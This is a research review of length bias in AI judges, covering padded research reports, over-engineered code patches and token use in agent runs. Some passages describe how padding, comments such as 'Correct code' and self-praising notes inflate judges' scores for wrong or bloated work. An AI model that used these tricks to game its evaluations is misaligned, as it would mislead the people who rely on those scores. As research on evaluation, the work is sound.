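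Han and colleagues computed a separate correlation for each task to check whether opposite preferences on different tasks were cancelling each other out. The correlation was between −0.2 and 0.2 on 36 of the 50 tasks, above 0.2 on 10, and below −0.2 on 4. The rank correlations were slightly more spread out, with 32 tasks between −0.2 and 0.2.

The same 16 systems appear in all 50 tasks, so the 50 results are not independent. If the true correlation were zero and the 16 reports on each task were unrelated, about 27 of the 50 correlations would fall between −0.2 and 0.2. The actual count was 36, which suggests that the systems' habits recur from task to task. If a long-winded system also reasons poorly, then on every task its low scores will offset any preference the judges have for length.

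DEER's results may differ from those in RubricAtlas because Wang and colleagues' regression removes each agent's average, while the correlations in DEER mix differences between systems with differences between reports by the same system. In DEER, models that reasoned without searching the web wrote higher-scoring reports than the dedicated research agents. A regression with system effects on the same 800 reports would make the two studies easier to compare.

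The rubrics differ too. RubricAtlas lists many specific analyses and counts how many a report contains. With DEER, the judge rates how fully and how well a report meets more general standards, and 35 of the 101 items concern quality alone. Extra text can fill a gap in coverage, but it doesn't necessarily improve the logic of an argument. For one DEER item, though, the judge does assess whether the introduction has "adequate length".

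Han and colleagues limited their length analysis to five of the benchmark's seven dimensions. One of the dimensions they left out, information sufficiency, rewards quantity by formula. If a report contains N acceptable claims, its score for the amount of information is

min(⌊(N − 1)/15⌋ + 1, 10),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. A report with 60 such claims scores 4, and one with 120 scores 8. Similar formulas count supporting citations and references. The claims from outside sources have to be supported, but the printed definition also counts restatements of the report's own content. A conclusion that repeats 15 earlier points would therefore gain a mark on this measure, whatever the judge thinks of length.

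### What does the 7.7% figure measure?

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, attribute 7.7% of judges' errors to "structural / length bias". That is only 4 of 52 errors, all from 20 hard cases they selected by hand. An automated classification of every error the same three judges made gives 5.5%. These judges chose the wrong report in about 20% of pairs, so errors from this bias would make up only about 1% of all their judgments.

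Even that does not estimate length bias in ordinary use. To stop judges from using length as a shortcut, Liu and colleagues kept only groups of reports whose lengths, excluding web addresses, differed by no more than 10%. Even a strong preference for long reports would seldom have affected a judge's choices. The category also combines length with headings, diagrams and other formatting.

The example for this category is hard to reconcile with the filter. It compares a 6.2-kilobyte report that cites the official specification of a communication protocol with a 27-kilobyte report that relies on a blog for its performance figures. DeepSeek-V3 preferred the longer report and praised its diagrams, code and clear headings. It made around 80% of the errors in this category.

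Classifying errors by the judge's explanation can also miss length bias, because a judge can favour a longer report without mentioning its length. In the largest category, 63.5% of the 52 errors, the judge gave weight to qualities that were not in the rubric, some of which may be more common in longer reports. The 7.7% figure is therefore best read as the share of these selected errors in which the judge visibly relied on structure or length.

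### Do itemised rubrics reduce length bias or reward coverage?

A specific checklist can expose a long report that avoids the question. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a chemist who asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The agent wrote about 12,000 tokens, mostly on the general use of simulation software, with only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max gave the report 9.26, while human graders gave it 5.87. A checklist item on how the report handles uncertain orientation would have directed the judge to those few sentences.

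Chen and colleagues also found that judges agreed more closely with human experts when given a rubric. Averaged over the judges, accuracy in ordering pairs of reports rose from 55% to 71% on one set of research reports and from 42% to 48% on another. These results show that rubrics improve grading overall, but they don't isolate the effect of rubrics on length bias.

Longer reports still tend to score higher when judges use detailed rubrics. In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) graded three commercial research agents against more than 2,500 criteria written by experts. The correlation between length and score was about 0.20 to 0.28 for the agents from Google and OpenAI, and lower for Perplexity's, which wrote much shorter reports. The researchers attribute the pattern mainly to long reports containing more information. But they acknowledge that judges might favour length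 even on specific criteria, and that only an experiment with content held constant could show whether they do. Because the correlations compare reports on different tasks, another possible explanation is that tasks calling for long reports are easier to score well on.

Some rubrics favor longer reports by design. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) grades reports only on how much relevant knowledge they cover, using an average of about 306 rubric items per task. A 1,200-word report has about four words per item, so it can't cover everything, however concise it is. The best of the 16 agents tested, Claude Opus 5, scored 57% for overall coverage. Report length may account for some of the differences between agents, but we can't tell how much from the coverage scores alone.

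Rewarding real coverage isn't a length bias, but a rubric that does so can still favour reports that few people would want to read. In the RubricAtlas experiment, adding 40% irrelevant text did not detectably lower the score, because the scoring has no general deduction for irrelevance. An agent that includes everything it finds risks little under such a rubric and may satisfy another checkpoint by luck.

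## Do judges reward over-engineered code?

A coding agent can also lengthen its work by writing more code than the task needs. In experiments with judges from 2024 and early 2025, large amounts of useless code made one judge more lenient, while small amounts made some judges more lenient and others stricter. Later models often overlook unnecessary code, which is a different fault from preferring it. Nobody appears to have run the most direct test, in which a judge would score a minimal fix and an over-engineered fix that behave identically.

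### One bug, two fixes

Suppose an online shop has a function that averages a product's ratings, and it crashes when a product has no ratings. One agent adds three lines that check for an empty list and return "no rating". Another agent replaces the function with a 60-line class with options for rounding, giving recent reviews more weight, and choosing what to return when the list is empty. Nobody asked for these options, and the shop uses only the defaults. Both fixes pass every test, so the test results don't distinguish them.

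A maintainer, the person who decides which changes enter a project, would notice 57 more lines to review and three options that somebody has to document and test. Later developers would also have to work out whether anything depends on those options. A model judge could detect all of this if it sees the code. It should still score the two fixes equally if the rubric covers only correctness, but if the rubric covers maintainability, equal scores would be too generous to the class.

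*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several reasons a patch (a set of changes to a codebase) can be too long. An over-engineered patch adds structure that the problem doesn't require, such as new classes, configuration options or layers of indirection. A verbose patch does the same thing as a shorter one in more lines. Other patches change things unrelated to the bug or guard against errors that won't occur. The class in the example is over-engineered in this narrow sense, but most experiments on judges have added other kinds of useless code.

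### Adding code that does nothing

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested six judges, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on solutions to programming-contest problems. For each of five programming languages, they took 200 problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and removed all comments from the solutions. They then edited the programs without changing their behaviour and asked the judges whether each program was correct.

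One edit added an unused function, copied from a correct solution to a different problem. It changed accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points across judges and languages, in no consistent direction. GPT-4o became stricter on Python programs, passing 77.7% of correct ones instead of 84.7%, and 32.8% of wrong ones instead of 36.9%. Gemini 2.0 Flash became more lenient on the same programs, so Moon and colleagues tested it on programs with more unused functions.

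| Unused functions added | Correct programs that Gemini passed | Wrong programs that Gemini passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.7% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 81.6% | 43.2% |
| 2 | 82.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 | 85.0% | 50.3% |
| 6 | 88.2% | 55.1% |
| 8 | 89.3% | 53.4% |

Pass rates rise for both correct and wrong programs, as they would if the judge favoured the added material. The rise is 17 points for wrong programs and 10 for correct ones, so Gemini also became worse at telling them apart. Adding eight functions made the programs five to six times as long. From the first row to the last, the pass rate rises by about 5 points per log unit of length for correct programs and 10 for wrong ones.

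This is good evidence that useless code can earn undeserved credit, but the larger additions involved only one judge and one language. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of length and apparent complexity. An unused function is also easier to dismiss than the 60-line class, because a judge that follows the program's flow can ignore code that nothing calls but has to read the class to find out whether the bug is gone.

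Comments had a larger effect than a single unused function. When Moon and colleagues added the comment "Correct code" to the top of Python programs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 34.7% of the wrong ones instead of 19.3%, and 82.8% of the correct ones instead of 64.2%. Over-engineered patches often come with explanatory comments, so a judge that scores them highly may be responding to claims in the comments rather than to the amount of code.

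Replacing variable names with longer strings of random letters also made Gemini more lenient, even though this adds no code and makes a program harder for people to read. Asking Gemini to write test cases before giving its verdict didn't remove the problem. Adding one unused function still raised its pass rate for wrong programs by 5.2 points, compared with 6.7 under the ordinary prompt.

### Telling the judge that one answer is more thorough

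In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) changed the judge's prompt but not the code. Judges chose between a good and a bad answer to the same task, which was to write code, repair it or write tests. To test for verbosity bias, the researchers attached a long, self-justifying note to one answer. Other notes described one answer as, for example, a refined version or the work of a well-known model. Each pair appeared in both orders, so the note sometimes favoured the good answer and sometimes the bad one.

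The judges' accuracy often rose when the note favoured the good answer and fell sharply when it favoured the bad one. Zhao and colleagues report that verbosity was among the cues that strongly affected their two open judges, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. A third judge, based on GPT, was also easy to influence. Its accuracy on test-writing tasks fell from 77.5% to 62.5% when a note about rich formatting and trivia was added. These results may not apply to stronger judges, because the two Qwen models are very small and one general-purpose Qwen set-up gave a verdict in the required format only about 44% of the time.

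The experiment shows that a prompt can steer a judge, but not that the judge favors verbose code. A judge that follows whatever is in its prompt would follow the note even if it had no preference about program length, while one with a strong preference for long programs might ignore the note because the programs themselves had not changed.

Agents write such notes themselves. The agent that wrote the 60-line class might finish by calling it robust and extensible, and a judge that reads the whole trajectory would see both the code and the description. An evaluator has to vary the two separately to find out which one affects the score.

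### How much unnecessary code do agents write?

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, had agents build programs in stages, extending their own earlier code each time the requirements changed. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 stages in total. Hidden tests check correctness, and two formulas, which involve no model judge, measure the quality of the code. The first, verbosity, is the share of lines that either match one of 137 wasteful patterns or duplicate other code. The second, structural erosion, measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complex. Each function f has a mass,

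mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f),

where CC is the number of independent paths through the function and SLOC is its number of lines. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose that a program has one function with a CC of 12 and 100 lines, and six with a CC of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 12 × 10 = 120 and the small ones have 20 each, so erosion is 120/240 = 0.5.

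| | Agents | 473 human-written Python repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Structural erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |

Verbosity rose during 75.5% of the agents' runs, and erosion during 77%. In one run, a function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages. The comparison with people is rough, because the programs in the repositories differ from those in the benchmark, and because Orlanski and colleagues based some of the 137 patterns on waste they had seen in agents' code.

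Neither formula would detect the over-engineered fix. If the 60-line class has short methods and no duplicated or flagged lines, it enlarges both denominators without adding to either numerator, so both scores improve. Erosion is closer to the opposite fault, in which an agent keeps adding to one huge function instead of creating the structure the program needs.

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) took 7,660 successful runs by 18 models, undid each block of changes in turn, and reran the task's tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developers. But 61% of the extra edits (the unneeded blocks plus all changes to tests) were tests, and another 13% were documentation. On average, about 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were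 unneeded, compared with 14% for developers. In DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks, the figures were about 20% for agents and 21% for developers.

Agents do 4.5 percentage points worse than developers on SWE-bench Verified under a stricter check, which also counts a block as needed if it reproduces the developers' behaviour on inputs the tests don't cover. This check favours developers because their own patch is the standard. The ranking of agents and developers therefore depends on who defines necessary behaviour.

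Undoing one block at a time can also miss over-engineering. If an experimenter deletes the 60-line class but leaves the code that calls it, the program breaks, so the class counts as needed. The method finds unnecessary parts of a patch, but it can miss a simpler design that would have made the whole patch unnecessary.

Wang, Yang and colleagues compared the length of successful patches with that of the human fixes, after removing tests, documentation and newly added files. For every model they examined, more than 15% of patches were over 1.5 times as long as the human fix. Goel and colleagues found that a model's code edits are typically about as long as the developers'. Both findings can be true, because a substantial minority of bloated patches need not change the median. Averaging length ratios can also mislead. If one patch is twice as long as the human fix and another is half as long,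 their average ratio is 1.25, even though the two differences are proportionally equal.

Models don't always write longer code. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of 628 studies on improving the quality of generated code, Kadam (2026) cites a comparison in which models' programs were shorter but more complicated than the reference solutions. Kadam suggests that training may encourage verbosity, but notes that the supporting evidence doesn't come from studies of code quality.

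### Do judges notice unnecessary code?

The best evidence that judges overlook poor but working code comes from *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes AXIOM, a method for producing programs of known quality. Models damaged good programs with edits such as adding unreachable code, duplicating code or nesting conditions more deeply. A human expert then scored each program from 0 to 5 by how much work it needed before release. A program that works but needs tidying gets 3 or 4.

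The judges used DeepSeek-V3.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash with three grading procedures. Their task was in effect to separate clean programs from working but untidy ones, and they reached a Matthews correlation of only 5% to 15%, where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. Simple formulas that compare a program with a reference solution reached 25% to 33%. The formulas had an advantage, because the judges did not need a reference and some of the clean programs were the reference solutions themselves.

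These judges were also too harsh overall. Excluding programs paired with the wrong task, the true scores averaged 2.94, while the judges' averages ranged from 1.39 to 2.36. If a program counts as clean only when the judge gives it a 5, a harsh judge will do badly even if it ranks clean programs above untidy ones. The result is good evidence that the judges' code-quality scores are unreliable, but weak evidence that the judges can't tell clean code from untidy code, and no evidence that they preferred untidy code.

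Goel and colleagues asked newer models to justify every change in their own finished patches and to drop any they couldn't justify. By the stricter check, 65.7% of the code the models dropped was unneeded, but they dropped only 35.5% of all the unneeded code. An independent judge might do better, because a model may be biased toward keeping its own work.

Models find causes of bloat when told to look for them. Wang, Yang and colleagues showed GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 successful patches that were longer than the human fix. The models attributed the extra length to verbose implementation in about 60% of these patches and to over-engineering in about 10%, though the categories overlap. But the prompt told them that the patch was too long, asked them to treat the human fix as optimal, and required at least one reason. An ordinary judge gets no such instructions, and the exercise doesn't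 show whether it would score bloated patches lower.

Judges may also give less weight than developers to the qualities that a bloated patch lacks. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) estimated how much weight each group gives to different features of code. Judges gave too little weight to clear, unambiguous code when the task was to edit existing code, and too much weight to explanation in chat. A judge with these weights could prefer the 60-line class if it came with a good explanation, even if the judge gave no weight to length or extra structure in themselves.

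Automatic code checkers can't show whether a judge is right. Kadam also reran ten techniques for improving code, one of which feeds a checker's warnings back to the model that wrote the program. This technique reduced the number of warnings, but a model judge rated the resulting code lower for every model tested. The lower ratings may reflect a real loss of quality or the judge's preference for the features that the checker warned about. Deciding between these explanations requires human reviewers.

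### What maintainers reject

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked four maintainers of three Python projects to review 296 patches written by AI agents. The main analysis used patches that had passed the SWE-bench tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch, and METR told them to disregard missing tests. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Even after adjusting for this strictness, METR found that maintainers would decline to merge roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

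This shows that passing the tests poorly predicts whether a maintainer will accept a patch, but it doesn't show how often over-engineering is the reason for rejection. Maintainers chose among three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't fix the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. The last category combines verbose code with bad style and departures from the project's conventions. The newest agent in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. Human contributors usually revise their work after feedback, but the agents had no chance to do so.

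Some of what maintainers want can be turned into tests. *SWE-Gate* (2026) tests for requirements that reviewers raised on real projects, such as compatibility, and reports that many patches violate these requirements even though they pass the functional tests. Such a test would catch the 60-line class only if a reviewer's objection to it could be written as an automated check.

Other work tests model reviewers on patches that pass the usual tests but are wrong. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) gave Claude 5.5 models 90 patches from the web framework Django, a mix of such cases and controls. After the researchers corrected the labels, 55 patches were wrong and 35 correct. The labels cover correctness, not bloat. An evaluator could still measure how the reviewers' verdicts on the correct patches vary with patch length, but 35 patches are too few for a precise estimate.

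### The missing experiment

No judge in these studies scores both a minimal and an over-engineered version of the same agent patch. An experiment could start with real bugs and make four versions of each fix, shown here with the line counts from the example.

| Version | Lines added | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal fix | 3 | Baseline |
| Over-engineered fix | 60 | Adds unneeded classes and options |
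| Wordy fix | 60 | Adds length without new structure |
| Minimal fix with unused code | 60 | Repeats the edit used by Moon and colleagues |

All four versions should pass the project's tests and give the same results on a wide range of other inputs. They should have no comments, and the judge should not see a closing message from the agent, since both can affect the score. The experimenter would also make four versions of a fix that fails, to see whether added structure makes the judge more likely to accept wrong code. As in any padding test, the judge should see pairs in both orders and grade some patches twice.

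If the rubric covers only correctness and the over-engineered fix still scores higher than the wordy one, that would suggest the judge rewards structure. If all three long versions gain equally under that rubric, that would suggest it rewards length.

A rubric that covers maintainability needs a human standard. Maintainers who don't know the purpose of the experiment would score the same patches on the same scale, and the bias would be

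(J_over − J_min) − (M_over − M_min),

where J is the judge's average score, M is the maintainers', and the subscripts stand for the over-engineered and minimal versions. Suppose that both give the minimal fix 8 out of 10, but the maintainers give the over-engineered one 5 and the judge gives it 7. The judge prefers the minimal fix, yet the bias is (−1) − (−3) = +2 points in favour of over-engineering, because the judge takes off too little.

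Artificial patches may be easier to recognise than the ones agents write, so the experiment should include some that agents wrote. Goel and colleagues' method of removing unneeded code blocks could supply shorter versions, but most of the blocks are unsuitable. In their SWE-bench Verified data, 89% of the unneeded blocks they probed changed the program's behaviour, for example by suppressing an error, so a judge could reasonably prefer either version. The remaining 11%, about 390 blocks, are redundant checks that do nothing. These could be used to test whether judges reward useless code, although each is probably too small to show much about how judges would treat a 60-line class.

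## Do successful runs use more tokens than failed ones?

When one agent works through many tasks, its failed runs are usually longer than its successful ones, but among many agents attempting the same task, those that solve it tend to take slightly more steps than those that fail. Both results hold in a single set of 9,374 coding runs, where project tests rather than a model judge decided which runs succeeded.

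An accurate judge would tend to give an agent lower scores on tasks where its runs are longer. When different agents attempt the same task, it would tend to give the longer runs higher scores. An evaluator could mistake either pattern for length bias.

### What explained 80% of the variance on BrowseComp?

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a research agent that divides a question among several subagents. On BrowseComp, which tests how well agents find obscure information on the web, token usage alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Token usage, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%. Anthropic takes this as support for its design, since several agents can use more tokens on a question than one can.

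The passage doesn't specify which tokens Anthropic counted or what each data point was. A data point could be a single run, a question averaged over several runs, or a configuration (such as a model with a certain token budget) averaged over all the questions. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes the 80% as a share of "performance differences" in internal testing, which fits any of these units.

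Single runs seem the least likely source of the 80% figure. A run either finds the answer or doesn't, and most of the variance in such outcomes is hard to explain. If half of all runs succeed, token usage could explain 80% of the variance only by separating successes from failures almost perfectly, for example by splitting the runs into one half that succeeds 95% of the time and another that succeeds 5% of the time. Averages over many questions are much less noisy, so a regression on them can reach 80% more easily. Anthropic also compares upgrading a model with doubling its token budget, which suggests that it tested several configurations.

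If the data points are configurations, we can't tell from the 80% whether successful runs use more tokens than failed ones. The following invented numbers show why.

| Configuration | Success rate | Average tokens, all runs | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small budget | 20% | 100,000 | 60,000 | 110,000 |
| Medium budget | 40% | 200,000 | 140,000 | 240,000 |
| Large budget | 60% | 400,000 | 320,000 | 520,000 |

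Across configurations, the success rate rises 20 points with each doubling of average token usage, so the logarithm of token usage explains 100% of the variance in success rate between configurations. Yet within every configuration, failed runs use more tokens than successful ones. Failed runs also use more overall, averaging about 244,000 tokens compared with about 217,000 for successful runs when each configuration has the same number of runs.

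The 80% comes from a regression on token usage alone, so it includes part of what tool calls and model choice would explain. An agent that makes more tool calls reads more tokens, and some models habitually use more tokens than others. If Anthropic had entered model choice into the regression first, token usage might have added much less than 80%.

The share of variance explained is also the same whether performance rises or falls with token usage. In a regression with one predictor, an 80% share corresponds to a correlation of either 0.89 or −0.89. Only Anthropic's discussion indicates that performance rose with token usage.

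### One agent, many tasks

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared successful and failed runs by three coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, two selections of bug reports from the same benchmark. Failed runs were longer on average in all six comparisons.

| Agent | Benchmark | Average steps, successful runs | Average steps, failed runs | Failed runs longer by |
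|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Lite | 61.0 | 79.9 | 31.0% |
| OpenHands | Verified | 54.1 | 98.6 | 82.5% |
| SWE-agent | Lite | 158.4 | 178.3 | 12.6% |
| SWE-agent | Verified | 152.0 | 180.1 | 18.5% |
| Prometheus | Lite | 87.2 | 136.5 | 56.6% |
| Prometheus | Verified | 146.6 | 220.9 | 50.7% |

Majgaonkar and colleagues count the agent's thought, its action and the action's result as separate steps, so one round of the loop can count as three steps. Their percentages are therefore easier to compare with other studies than their raw step counts.

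All six differences are at least three times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. But length is a poor guide to whether any single run succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands' successful runs took 18 to 295 steps, and its failed runs took 24 to 297. Failed runs also varied more, with a standard deviation of 81 steps, compared with 40 for successful ones. Majgaonkar and colleagues infer that some failures end fairly quickly while others last much longer.

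*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) studied a much larger group of 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The agents combined 14 language models or model pairings with eight frameworks, the programs that run the model in a loop and supply its tools. Every agent's failed runs were again longer on average than its successful ones, by 14.0% (OpenHands with GPT-5) to 111.9% (SWE-agent with a 32-billion-parameter model).

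Cliff's delta ranged from 0.17 to 0.57 across agents. If there are no ties, this means that a randomly chosen failed run is longer than a randomly chosen successful one about 59% of the time for the agent with the weakest effect and 78% of the time for those with the strongest.

The two studies are not fully independent. Both teams downloaded runs from the benchmark's public archive, and they probably analysed the same runs for two agents. In Majgaonkar and colleagues' data, OpenHands solved 265 of the 500 Verified tasks and SWE-agent solved 333, which matches the success rates of 53.0% and 66.6% that Mehtiyev and Assunção give for two of their agents. The overlap shows that the counting method makes little difference to how much longer failed runs appear. For OpenHands, failed runs were 82.5% longer in one study and 82.2% longer in the other. For SWE-agent, they were 18.5% and 17.5% longer.

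### Difficulty or persistence?

An agent's failed runs might be longer because hard tasks take more work and also fail more often. Mehtiyev and Assunção support this explanation by showing that every agent took more steps on tasks that fewer of the 19 agents solved. The rank correlations between a task's solve rate and run length ranged from −0.13 to −0.57.

This evidence is partly circular. Agents may keep trying when they are failing, which would make runs longer on tasks that most agents fail, even if those tasks don't otherwise need more steps. Comparing an agent's successful runs on easy and hard tasks would help separate the effects of difficulty and persistence.

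Models seem to differ in how persistent they are. Bai and colleagues ran eight models in the same framework on SWE-bench Verified and compared 230 tasks that every model solved with 100 that every model failed. The models generally used more tokens on the failed tasks, but the increase was under 500,000 tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 and about 2 million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models keep exploring and retrying because they can't reliably recognise when a task is beyond them.

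The rule for ending a run also affects whether failed runs are longer than successful ones. In *AgentProcessBench*, failed runs were longer on three of four task sets. The exception was BFCL, a tool-calling test that ends a round of interaction as soon as the agent does anything other than call a tool. Under this rule, an agent that stops calling tools too early fails after a short run.

Adjusting for human estimates of difficulty would not solve the problem, because those estimates predict token usage poorly. Bai and colleagues found a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of only 0.32 between token usage and experts' estimates of how long a developer would need for the task. Of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

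The ratings can also miss what makes a task hard for agents. Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 tasks that no agent solved, although the developers' fix changed ten lines or fewer in one file. Human annotators had put four of them in the easiest category. In one, the plotting library Matplotlib doubled a figure's resolution each time a user saved and reloaded it. The best agent spent 61 steps and edited four files that control how figures appear on screen, which was the wrong part of the program. The developers' three-line fix changed how the figure was saved.

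### One task, many agents

Comparing successful and failed runs on the same task controls for task difficulty. This is possible only for contested tasks, which some agents solve and others fail. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, 55 of the 500 tasks were solved by no agent and 29 by every agent, which leaves 416 contested tasks.

For each contested task, the paper compares the average number of steps taken by agents that solved it with the average for agents that failed. Across the 416 tasks, solvers averaged 44.0 steps and agents that failed averaged 39.6, so solvers took about 11% more. The paper gives the difference as 10.0% because it divides by the solvers' average. Solvers averaged more steps on 263 tasks (63%), far more than chance would explain.

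Mehtiyev and Assunção say the earlier link between length and failure was confounded by task difficulty and reverses once they control for it. Their comparison removes differences between tasks but introduces differences between agents, which the earlier comparison of each agent with itself had excluded. They acknowledge that agent identity confounds the comparison within tasks. Agents that solve a task could take more steps because the extra steps help, or because better agents are more thorough.

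Some of the agents' habits do correlate with success. Agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks (a rank correlation of 0.68), as did those that spent a larger share of their steps on testing and other validation (0.50). Agents that made more edits in their first ten steps solved fewer (−0.78). Mehtiyev and Assunção examined six agents more closely and found that their habits were much the same on small and large fixes.

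With only 19 agents, these correlations are imprecise, and the one for validation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. There are also clear exceptions, such as Trae running the Doubao model, which solved 78.5% of tasks while spending only 0.1% of its steps on validation.

Runs of similar length can also contain very different work. On one task from the web framework Django, SWE-agent took 37 steps with Claude 4 Sonnet and 36 with GPT-4. Claude read the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit, checked it several times, and solved the task. GPT-4 found the right file but produced 28 syntax errors while editing it, never ran the project's tests, and failed.

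These figures count steps, so they don't establish that solvers used more tokens. If every run started with 5,000 tokens and added 1,000 per step, as in the auth.ts example, 44.0 steps would use about 21% more input tokens than 39.6. But real agents differ greatly in how much they read per step, so a solver could take more steps than a failed agent and still use fewer tokens. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5 in the same framework.

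### How both results can be true

A small example reproduces the reversal. Two agents, one careful and one hasty, each attempt five easy tasks and five hard ones. The careful agent takes more steps on every task and solves more tasks overall.

| | Five easy tasks | Five hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Careful agent | 30 steps each, solves 5 | 60 steps each, solves 2 |
| Hasty agent | 25 steps each, solves 3 | 50 steps each, solves 0 |

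Both agents' failed runs were longer on average than their successful ones. The careful agent's seven successes averaged 38.6 steps (five runs of 30 and two of 60), and its three failures all took 60. The hasty agent's three successes took 25 steps each, and its seven failures averaged 42.9 (two runs of 25 and five of 50).

Only the careful agent solved the four contested tasks, two of them easy and two hard. It took more steps than the hasty agent on all four, with 30 against 25 on each easy task and 60 against 50 on each hard one.

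Across all 20 runs, successes average 34.5 steps and failures average 48. This is Simpson's paradox, in which an association in the combined data reverses within the groups, which here are tasks. Hard tasks make failures longer in the combined data, but within a contested task only the difference between the two agents remains.

The example doesn't show whether extra steps help or hurt. For a given agent and level of difficulty, successful and failed runs have exactly the same length. The careful agent may succeed more often because it reads the code before editing, uses a better model, or takes the extra steps. The data can't distinguish these explanations.

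The result on contested tasks also depends on which agents are in the sample. Suppose a slow, weak agent replaces the hasty one and solves the same three tasks, but takes 40 steps on easy tasks and 80 on hard ones. Its failures are still longer than its successes, at 68.6 steps on average against 40. But on every contested task, the agent that succeeds now takes fewer steps than the one that fails, either 30 against 40 or 60 against 80. Kimi-K2 is a real agent of this kind, with the highest token usage and the lowest accuracy of the eight models that Bai and colleagues tested. The 63% that Mehtiyev and Assunção report might therefore change with a different set of agents.

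A regression with both task and agent effects can account for these differences if some variation in length remains. In the original example, the careful agent takes exactly 20% more steps than the hasty one on every task, so the agent and the task together determine the logarithm of length, and the regression can't estimate a length slope. Mehtiyev and Assunção's data contain more variation but only one run for each agent on each task, so they can't be used to compare an agent's successful and failed attempts at the same task.

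In the example, stopping the careful agent after 45 steps would save 75 of its 450 steps but lose two of its seven successes. This also complicates a suggestion by Majgaonkar and colleagues that stopping some runs early could save computation on attempts likely to fail. Long runs are more likely to fail partly because they tend to be on hard tasks, and a success on a hard task may be worth the extra steps.

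### One agent, one task, several attempts

Comparing repeated attempts by one agent at the same task keeps stable differences between agents and between tasks from affecting the result. Bai and colleagues ran each of eight models four times on every SWE-bench Verified task. They ranked each set of four attempts from lowest to highest token cost, then compared accuracy at each rank using a mixed-effects regression, which allows groups in the data to have different baselines.

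In Bai and colleagues' main analysis, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest attempt to the second cheapest and then levelled off. The most expensive attempt typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. When they measured usage by output tokens alone, accuracy again improved at intermediate levels but then declined. They write in their introduction that accuracy degrades at the highest cost, which matches the output-token analysis better than the main one.

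The average can understate how strongly cost and success are related on tasks that a model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. If a model solves a task on all four attempts, or on none, its accuracy on that task is the same at every cost rank. If only a quarter of model-task pairs had mixed outcomes, a rise of 2 percentage points over all pairs would require a rise of 8 points among the mixed ones. Reporting the mixed pairs separately would show the size of the effect more clearly.

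A success rate that levels off as token use rises also doesn't mean that extra work has no effect. Suppose 60% of shorter attempts succeed. Half of the longer attempts are long because the agent checked its fix, and 80% of those succeed. The other half are long because the agent got lost, and 40% of those succeed. The longer attempts then also have an average success rate of 60%, even though the agent succeeds more often than in shorter attempts when it checks its fix and less often when it gets lost.

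Bai and colleagues found that agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files much more often in more expensive attempts. They suggest that many expensive failures involve redundant searching and editing. But they grouped attempts by cost, not by outcome, so their analysis doesn't show how much more repetition there was in failures than in successes.

Successful agents repeat themselves too. On the tasks that all eight models solved, around half of the file actions by the more expensive models, such as Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4, were repeats on the same file. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found that agents retried the same failed tool after about 47% of errors, whether or not the run eventually succeeded. Repetition adds to the cost of a run, but it isn't a reliable sign of failure. Some of it is useful, since an agent may reopen a file to check an edit.

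Even when the agent and task are the same, token usage depends partly on how well the run is going. An agent whose first fix works can stop, while one that starts with a wrong guess may need many more steps to recover. The wrong guess then causes both the extra tokens and the higher risk of failure. Testing whether extra tokens help requires an experiment that varies the token budget.

The table summarises the four comparisons.

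| Runs compared | Source | Result | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp results, with no unit given | Anthropic | Token usage explained 80% of performance variance, and Anthropic treats the link as positive | Differences between models and in the number of tool calls |
| One agent, different tasks | Majgaonkar and colleagues; Mehtiyev and Assunção | Failed runs had 12.6–82.5% more steps in the first study and 14.0–111.9% more in the second | Hard tasks take more steps and fail more often |
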